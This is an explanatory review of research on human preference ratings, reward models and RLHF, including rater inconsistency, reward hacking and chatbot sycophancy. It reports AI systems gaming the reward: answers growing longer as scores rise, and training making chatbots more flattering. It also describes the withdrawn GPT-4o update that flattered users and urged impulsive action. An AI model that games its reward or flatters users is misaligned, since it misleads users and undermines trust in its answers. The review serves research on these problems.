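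Disagreement between people limits how accurately a reward model can predict their votes. If 70 percent of people prefer answer A, a model that gives A the same score for everyone can be right about at most 70 percent of them, even if each person is perfectly consistent. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each item, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. An AI judge making two-way judgments was right on 93 percent of those items, but on 76 percent of the items where people agreed least.

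People sometimes disagree about whether either answer is better. When five people compared 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63 percent of their disagreements were between someone who judged the pair a tie and someone who preferred one answer. If a company doesn't allow ties, people have to choose an answer in such cases, and many of their choices may be close to arbitrary.

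### Whether raters repeat their judgments

People do not always make the same choice when they compare the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT, then compared two new answers to each, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely each time, 20 percent of judgments did not match the person's actual preference, and even a perfect model of those preferences would predict only 80 percent of judgments correctly.

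Participants repeated 74 percent of their strong preferences but 59 percent of their slight ones. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on strong preferences. It predicted 73 percent of these correctly, while existing reward models averaged 59 percent. By the same calculation, the limit on accuracy for strong preferences is about 85 percent. But the 74 percent repeat rate comes from 46 judgments, so we can't tell how much more accurate a model could get.

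*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency more thoroughly. The study asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their most common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. These figures are compatible with the lower repeat rate in the study of ChatGPT users, because someone who departs from her usual answer 20 percent of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only 68 percent of the time.

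The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. For the least consistent people, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher than for the most consistent. It also tended to rise with the number of choices made since training, which suggests that some of these people had changed how they decided. Others came to rely more on the one or two facts that mattered most to them. They may have been tired or have worked out what they thought, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone. A company would want to ignore the effects of fatigue but learn from a considered change of mind.

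Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that people always have a preference to measure. They examined PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people rated chatbot answers. Among 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person judged the same or nearly the same material, 20 percent differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these cases, the prompt and answer were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion to report. For example, one rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected these 44 cases because the ratings conflicted, so the result doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes.

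Inconsistency could also bias the average rating. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 19 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise that averages out. However, part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the rating scale. A person who rates nearly everything above 90 cannot contradict herself by 15 points, so harsh raters will look consistent even if they answer carelessly.

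The form of the question also matters, as it did for bets and refrigerators. Hritik Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that ratings of AI answers often disagree with direct comparisons of them. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from the PRISM study talked to four chatbots side by side, then rated and ranked them. The chatbot with the highest rating also came first in the ranking 69 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Ratings and rankings clearly reflect something in common, but a company that trained on ratings would often favour a different answer from one that trained on rankings.

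### One score for everyone

Conjoint analysis usually estimates partworths for each person or group, while a standard reward model pools everyone's choices. Pooling may not matter for forecasting shares. If 60 percent of people prefer a short answer and 40 percent a long one, a score gap of 0.41 in favour of the short answer predicts that split. But the company uses the scores to decide what the chatbot should write, and a chatbot that always picks the higher-scoring answer will give short answers to everyone, including the 40 percent who prefer long ones.

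*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) suggests replacing the single ranking of chatbots with a small set of rankings, so that for almost any vote, at least one of them predicts it. To use such a set for training, a company would also have to know which ranking applies to a new user.

So far, fitting the scores to individuals has helped little. Kirk and colleagues trained one version of a chatbot on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that also learned from each person's own ratings. When participants saw one answer from each of four versions, they chose the personalised one 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled one 28.5 percent and the original chatbot 22 percent. After longer conversations, the personalised version was not significantly more likely than the pooled one to come first. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), personal information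 improved predictions of PRISM choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the pooled data improved them by 1.11.

These results don't show that people want the same things. Half of the PRISM participants had six conversations or fewer. Chen and colleagues found that people differ consistently in how much they reward features such as length, but that so few conversations give poor estimates of those differences.

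### Features that nobody varied on purpose

In a choice experiment, the researcher varies the attributes separately to tell their effects apart. The two chatbot answers that a rater compares usually differ in many ways at once, and no researcher has controlled those differences. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume she likes small classes, but a standard preference model doesn't rule out that she prefers names that come earlier in the alphabet.

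Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for identifying which features make an answer more likely to be chosen in a set of comparisons. A program finds regular differences between the paired answers, such as the use of lists, and an AI model describes each difference in words. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after accounting for length. They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with a correct answer.

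A dataset can't reveal a preference for a kind of answer it doesn't include. If both answers in every pair take a secular view of a moral question, for example, people's choices can't show whether they would prefer a religious one. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 chatbots and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For another dataset, Community Alignment, researchers told one chatbot to write answers reflecting diverse values, and those answers varied more in what they recommended.

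When a feature does vary, its effect can be misleading. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. General hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic itself, and then give a low score to a good answer about reducing a house's environmental impact.

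The same feature can also have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer win on Reddit and LMArena, but make it more likely to lose in a dataset of comparisons by paid raters. Companies often mix such datasets to train reward models. If they don't record where each comparison came from, the model may learn that jokes make no difference, which is wrong for both groups.

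### Training against the score

A survey that slightly overstates how much people like quiet refrigerators will produce a slightly wrong forecast. A similar error in human ratings can become much larger when a company uses those ratings to train a chatbot, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including responses that score well only because of the error.

Here is a made-up example. Suppose readers like an answer more as it gets longer, up to 150 words, and then like it less. The company collects comparisons of answers between 50 and 100 words long, and fits a reward model in which each extra word adds the same amount:

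| Length in words | Value to readers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 75 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 150 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

For answers of 50 to 100 words, the score is off by at most 0.06 points and ranks every pair correctly. The chatbot then writes many answers of varying length. Longer answers score higher, so training makes them more likely, and the answers get longer with each round. At first this makes them better for readers too, but beyond 150 words they get worse while the score keeps rising. By 300 words, readers would prefer the 50-word answers the chatbot started with.

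Researchers call this reward hacking. Testing the reward model on more comparisons of 50 to 100 words would not reveal the problem, because the model makes large errors only on answers that no rater has seen.

Kirk and colleagues measured the beginning of such a process. The original PRISM study instructed its chatbots to keep their answers under 50 words, partly so that length would not influence the ratings. Training on those ratings still lengthened the chatbot's first answers from an average of 306 characters to 355, and it made the chatbot more flattering. Among first answers, each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being someone's favourite. By a rough calculation, 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by 1.25, which is most of the pooled version's advantage over the original chatbot (a factor of 1.31). Training can therefore amplify a feature that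 the people who collected the data had tried to keep out of it, though readers weren't necessarily worse off, since they may have wanted the extra detail.

Rewarding personalisation could do more harm. In the study of ChatGPT users, AI evaluators favoured answers that used personal information much more often than users did. When the researchers told the chatbot to use such information only if it would clearly help, users preferred the personalised answer to the plain one by 43 to 41 percent. When they told it to use as much as possible, users preferred the plain answer by 49 to 35 percent. Training a chatbot to please those evaluators could therefore push it towards answers that users like less, though the researchers did not test this by training one.

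A more serious flaw in LMArena votes is that voters often chose unsafe content over an appropriate refusal, as Movva and colleagues found. Refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. A reward model trained on these votes picked the right answer out of four on only 9 percent of Malik and colleagues' safety questions, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of the most affected comparisons, its accuracy rose to 46 percent, and it did no worse in other areas. But someone had to notice the problem and decide, on grounds other than the votes, that the voters were wrong.

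Developers also commonly limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original way of writing. In the made-up example, a suitable limit would stop the answers at about 150 words. But a company that sees only the scores can't tell whether it has stopped too early or too late. Another safeguard is to check the results with evaluators that played no part in training, as *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) does for AI-generated images. This works only if the new evaluators don't share the old one's errors, such as scoring long answers too highly. Asking people to compare the trained chatbot's new answers with its old ones is a more direct test, because they then see the 300-word answers.

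A reward model's hit rate still doesn't reliably predict how well the chatbot will turn out. Malik and colleagues found that their test was good at identifying reward models that could pick the best of several answers a chatbot had already written. It was less reliable for choosing a reward model for training, where results could be much worse if the reward model and the chatbot came from different model families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the rankings of reward models on three tests with the performance of chatbots trained with them. The highest rank correlation was only 0.37.

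### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that even perfectly measured preferences would be the wrong target for AI. They said an AI should instead meet standards suited to its role, and the people it affects should help set those standards. For example, a student may prefer a tutor who gives her the solution, but a good tutor sometimes makes her work it out. A more accurate reward model would only make an AI tutor better at giving her the solution.

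The usual reply is that training needs some measure of success, whatever the target is. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer, so nobody needs to say which answer they prefer. But somebody has to judge whether a tutor gave a student enough help, and people can disagree about that even when they follow a written standard. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people who compared answers to legal questions under detailed guidelines agreed about 80 percent of the time.

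The reply and the objection are about different questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what raters should judge, and a company could accept their view by asking raters "Which answer would a good tutor give?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" It would still have to find out whether raters understand the question in the same way and give the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues, who also think that developers should keep using human feedback, point out that consistency is not enough. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will judge consistently, but if the company meant "easy to act on", her judgments won't measure what it wanted to know.

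## What people say they want from an AI and what they reward

Companies that learn from ratings could also ask users directly what they want from a chatbot. Many already have a settings page where users can describe this, usually as general qualities such as accuracy or creativity. If people reward the qualities they name, a few questions might replace many ratings.

The PRISM dataset can be used to test whether people reward what they say they want from an AI, because it records both for the same participants. Before talking to any chatbot, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to say how important it was that an AI's answers were, for example, factual, creative or safe. They then held several conversations. At the start of each, up to four chatbots answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared 1,396 people's stated priorities on seven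 attributes with their ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 chatbots.

People rated nearly every attribute as important, as they often do in direct ratings. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factual answers 89. The only attribute that averaged well below 70 was reflecting the person's own values, at 54. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at which attributes each person rated above their own average.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

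To find out whether people who care about facts reward factual answers, a researcher has to measure how factual an answer is. Chen and colleagues tried three measures. The last column of this table shows how many more points people gave for an attribute when they ranked it one standard deviation higher, averaged over all seven attributes:

| Measure | How it works for "factual and informative" | Extra points |
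|---|---|---|
| Text feature | Counts numbers and capitalised words | 0.08 |
| Combination of features | Weights twelve text features to match how factual people found answers | 0.42 |
| Other people's perceptions | Averages how factual other participants found that chatbot's answers | 0.93 |

The link between priorities and ratings was clear when chatbots' attributes were measured by other people's perceptions, but so weak with text features that it could be due to chance. For example, if most participants find chatbot A more factual than B, and B more creative than A, someone who puts facts first will tend to rate A higher relative to B than someone who puts creativity first. The link disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired priorities with the wrong attributes, so it doesn't just reflect a general liking for better chatbots.

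Most of the text features were poor measures of what people perceived. The number of figures and names in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual people found it, and cautious phrases were almost unrelated to how safe they found it. But people found longer answers more factual. A person who wants facts might therefore reward long answers, and a researcher who counted figures and names would wrongly conclude that the person doesn't reward facts.

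### What people asked for in their own words

Length was the text feature most strongly related to ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. The survey had not asked about length, but some people brought it up in written comments after their conversations. Using software, Chen and colleagues found that 24 percent of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers and 7 percent for shorter ones. The software missed about four fifths of such requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

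People who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. If this pattern extended to people who asked for shorter answers every time, they would give length about 6 points less weight than people who never mentioned it, which would cancel the usual reward for a longer answer. The relative priorities people set with the sliders did not predict how much they rewarded length. As in the research on attitudes, specific statements predicted a specific behaviour better than general statements did.

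Even these comments improved predictions only slightly. A model of the average participant correctly predicted which of two new answers a person would rate higher 65.8 percent of the time. The comments improved on this at least as much as any other personal information did, but the gain was tiny compared with that from a better model of everyone's pooled ratings. A better pooled model can improve predictions for everyone, not only for the minority who comment on length.

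### Poor self-knowledge, poor measures or changing context

People may not fully know what drives their ratings, but that can't be the only reason for the weak link, because their priorities did match their ratings once the researchers measured attributes by other people's perceptions. In particular, people may not realise how much an answer's length sways them. When they explained why they had chosen an answer, their reasons closely matched how helpful or factual they found it and had little relation to its length. This is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, though, because they rated a fixed list of reasons that did not include length.

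Mismatched measures better explain the near-zero result with text features, because most of those features poorly captured what people perceived. It is harder to say how much better people's perceptions are as a measure, because they average the views of many participants, which reduces random error, and describe a chatbot in general rather than the answer on the screen. Researchers could separate these advantages by having independent readers judge the accuracy, safety and creativity of each answer.

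Chen and colleagues found that people gave length more weight when they had written a longer prompt or were discussing a controversial topic. Someone who wants a short answer about boiling eggs and a long one about immigration cannot express that with one slider. But these shifts appeared across participants in general, so a company could allow for them without asking each user.

### Returning participants and readers of fiction

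People's wishes might also have changed between stating them and rating answers, but in PRISM little time passed between the two, and Kirk and colleagues found that wishes were largely stable over a much longer period. When 530 participants returned after two years, 92 percent agreed that their original description of how an AI should behave still reflected what they wanted. The share using AI every day had risen from 5 to 32 percent by then. It is easy to agree with one's own old statement, but fewer than half edited theirs when given the chance, and most edits were small.

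Giving a chatbot a description of the user nevertheless made it less popular. Participants preferred its first answer 17.7 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary chatbot. This was an imperfect test of stated preferences, because some descriptions contained only facts such as age and employment, while others also summarised the person's past ratings. The chatbot with a description also wrote shorter answers, which seems to explain much of the difference.

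*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar et al., 2025) compared readers' stated tastes in fiction and poetry with their choices. Sixty readers answered 34 questions, including which genres they enjoyed and how much they valued surprising plots, and then chose between 100 pairs of short passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8 percent accuracy, while the best models that used survey answers reached 61 to 63 percent.

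That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of choices. Chung and colleagues tested the 75.8 percent model on ten choices at a time, checked it after each of ten rounds of training, and kept the best score. With so few choices per test, luck could add more than ten points to the best of ten scores. Some simpler methods, whose scores were not selected this way, predicted only 61 to 62 percent of choices from a reader's earlier ones, about the same as from the survey. Some of the survey models' accuracy may also come from tastes that most readers share, such as a liking for suspense. The study shows that stated tastes predict choices poorly, but it is less clear that a reader's earlier choices predict later ones much better.

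### Telling an AI what to do or showing it

An AI needs to know someone's preferences before it acts for her. If she asks it to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, it may buy a nonrefundable ticket with a long layover because she forgot to rule that out. She could instead show it flights she has chosen before. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which works better, using lotteries that could pay real money.

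Each of 267 people made 13 choices between two lotteries. While able to see these choices, they wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar lotteries. The AI's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only a person's first 13 choices, and another received only that person's instructions.

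| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries where one was clearly better | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from all 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they came from the harder pairs. When one lottery is clearly better, almost everyone chooses it, so the choice reveals little about the person.

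The AI-written instructions predicted about as well as the choices themselves, which suggests that these preferences can be put into words, but people have trouble doing it. People wrote 239 characters on average and often used words like "highest" and "chance", while the AI wrote 1,546 and referred more to expected value. But this result depends on the AI. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions were no better than people's own.

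The people who gained most from showing their choices were those who contradicted the standard theory of decisions under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. Dividing both chances of winning by four has reversed the preference, which the theory doesn't allow. The economist Maurice Allais described such contradictions in 1953. Ellis and Huang gave people four opportunities to contradict the theory. Among those who never did, choices predicted only about 1 percentage point better than instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who contradicted it all four times, the estimated advantage was about 7 points.

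Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. These people may also have described how they would like to choose, which is more consistent than how they do choose. In that case, an AI that followed their instructions might serve them better than one that copied their choices, even though the experiment would count its decisions as errors where it departed from those choices.

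The AI that used people's choices was more accurate than the one that used their instructions for 46 percent of people, less accurate for 28 percent, and equally accurate for the rest. Asked to pick one AI to choose for them, 82 percent picked one they expected to be at least as accurate as the other. But when the AIs differed in accuracy, only 56 percent picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. People greatly overestimated how much the methods differed, and those who trusted their instructions tended to be wrong about which method was better.

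The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which probably favoured the AI that saw choices. A traveller's past flights would be less helpful for booking her first hotel, while an instruction such as "I don't want to arrive after midnight" would still apply. Instructions and past choices can also conflict. When the models had both and the two implied different decisions, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent.

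### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after adding these ratings to the signals it used in training. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

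OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI thought users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

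The trial before the release is more informative about approval as a measure. A few users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

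Someone who clicks thumbs-up when ChatGPT praises her plan to quit her job is judging how the answer reads. She may not find out for months whether the advice was good. In the GPT-4o case, it was OpenAI that decided to withdraw the update, and it did not publish figures on users' later opinions, so the case doesn't show that the people who liked the update changed their minds.

### How people rate flattery and what it does to them

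Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how people rated sycophantic answers and how those answers affected them. They had 800 people talk to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

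People rated the agreeable version's answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. They were also 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Another 804 people, who imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single answer, gave similar ratings, and the effects on their judgment were larger.

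The other chatbot condemned people rather than staying neutral, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flattery. Some of the difference may arise because people dislike being condemned, and because condemnation makes them more willing to apologise. The study also measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether anyone apologised. It does show that people can approve more of a chatbot that makes them less inclined to consider their own faults.

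People described the agreeable chatbot as fair or objective about as often as the critical one, so they did not necessarily want flattery instead of honesty. A person could sincerely ask for honest advice and then reward flattery because she mistakes it for honesty.

Later experiments included more neutral alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the flattering one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Participants were especially likely to say the flattering chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice than to say so of the other chatbots.

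Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, point out that people in an international survey mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. They had 200 people discuss political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a chatbot. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the chatbot's answers to factual questions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement ended up with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version and 9 percent for the most flattering one. Yet participants rated their satisfaction with the accurate version 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary one, and rated it less respectful and less trustworthy.

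Participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual test, so this result does not mean that they preferred wrong answers. The accurate version disagreed more and may also have sounded colder. Participants also rated the two deliberately flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 participants make economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, some of them after talking to a chatbot. People found a more flattering version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Weaker evidence suggested that they were also less willing to use it again.

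The ordinary version already gave 63 percent more arguments for what a person was inclined to do than against it. Its advice still brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent expected the advice to drive people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users discount a chatbot's usual flattery and still learn from the facts and counterarguments it offers.

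These results are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. Ordinary chatbots may already agree about as much as most people want, so making them more critical lowers their ratings, while making them more flattering leaves their ratings unchanged or lowers them. The type of conversation probably matters too. Someone describing a quarrel may want support, whereas someone deciding how to invest has more reason to want information.

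People also reward specific, tailored advice more than flattery. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge scored conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. People's ratings were 2.3 points higher out of 100 for each extra point for flattery, and 4.9 points higher for each extra point for specific, tailored advice. Training on people's ratings had increased both traits by about half a point.

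*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between two answers, which researchers use to study or train chatbots. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the two answers were often equally validating, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A company that penalised all agreement would therefore also penalise a chatbot for correctly telling users they are right. To penalise only flattery, the company has to find out whether the user's claim or plan deserves support, which it cannot learn from a thumbs-up.
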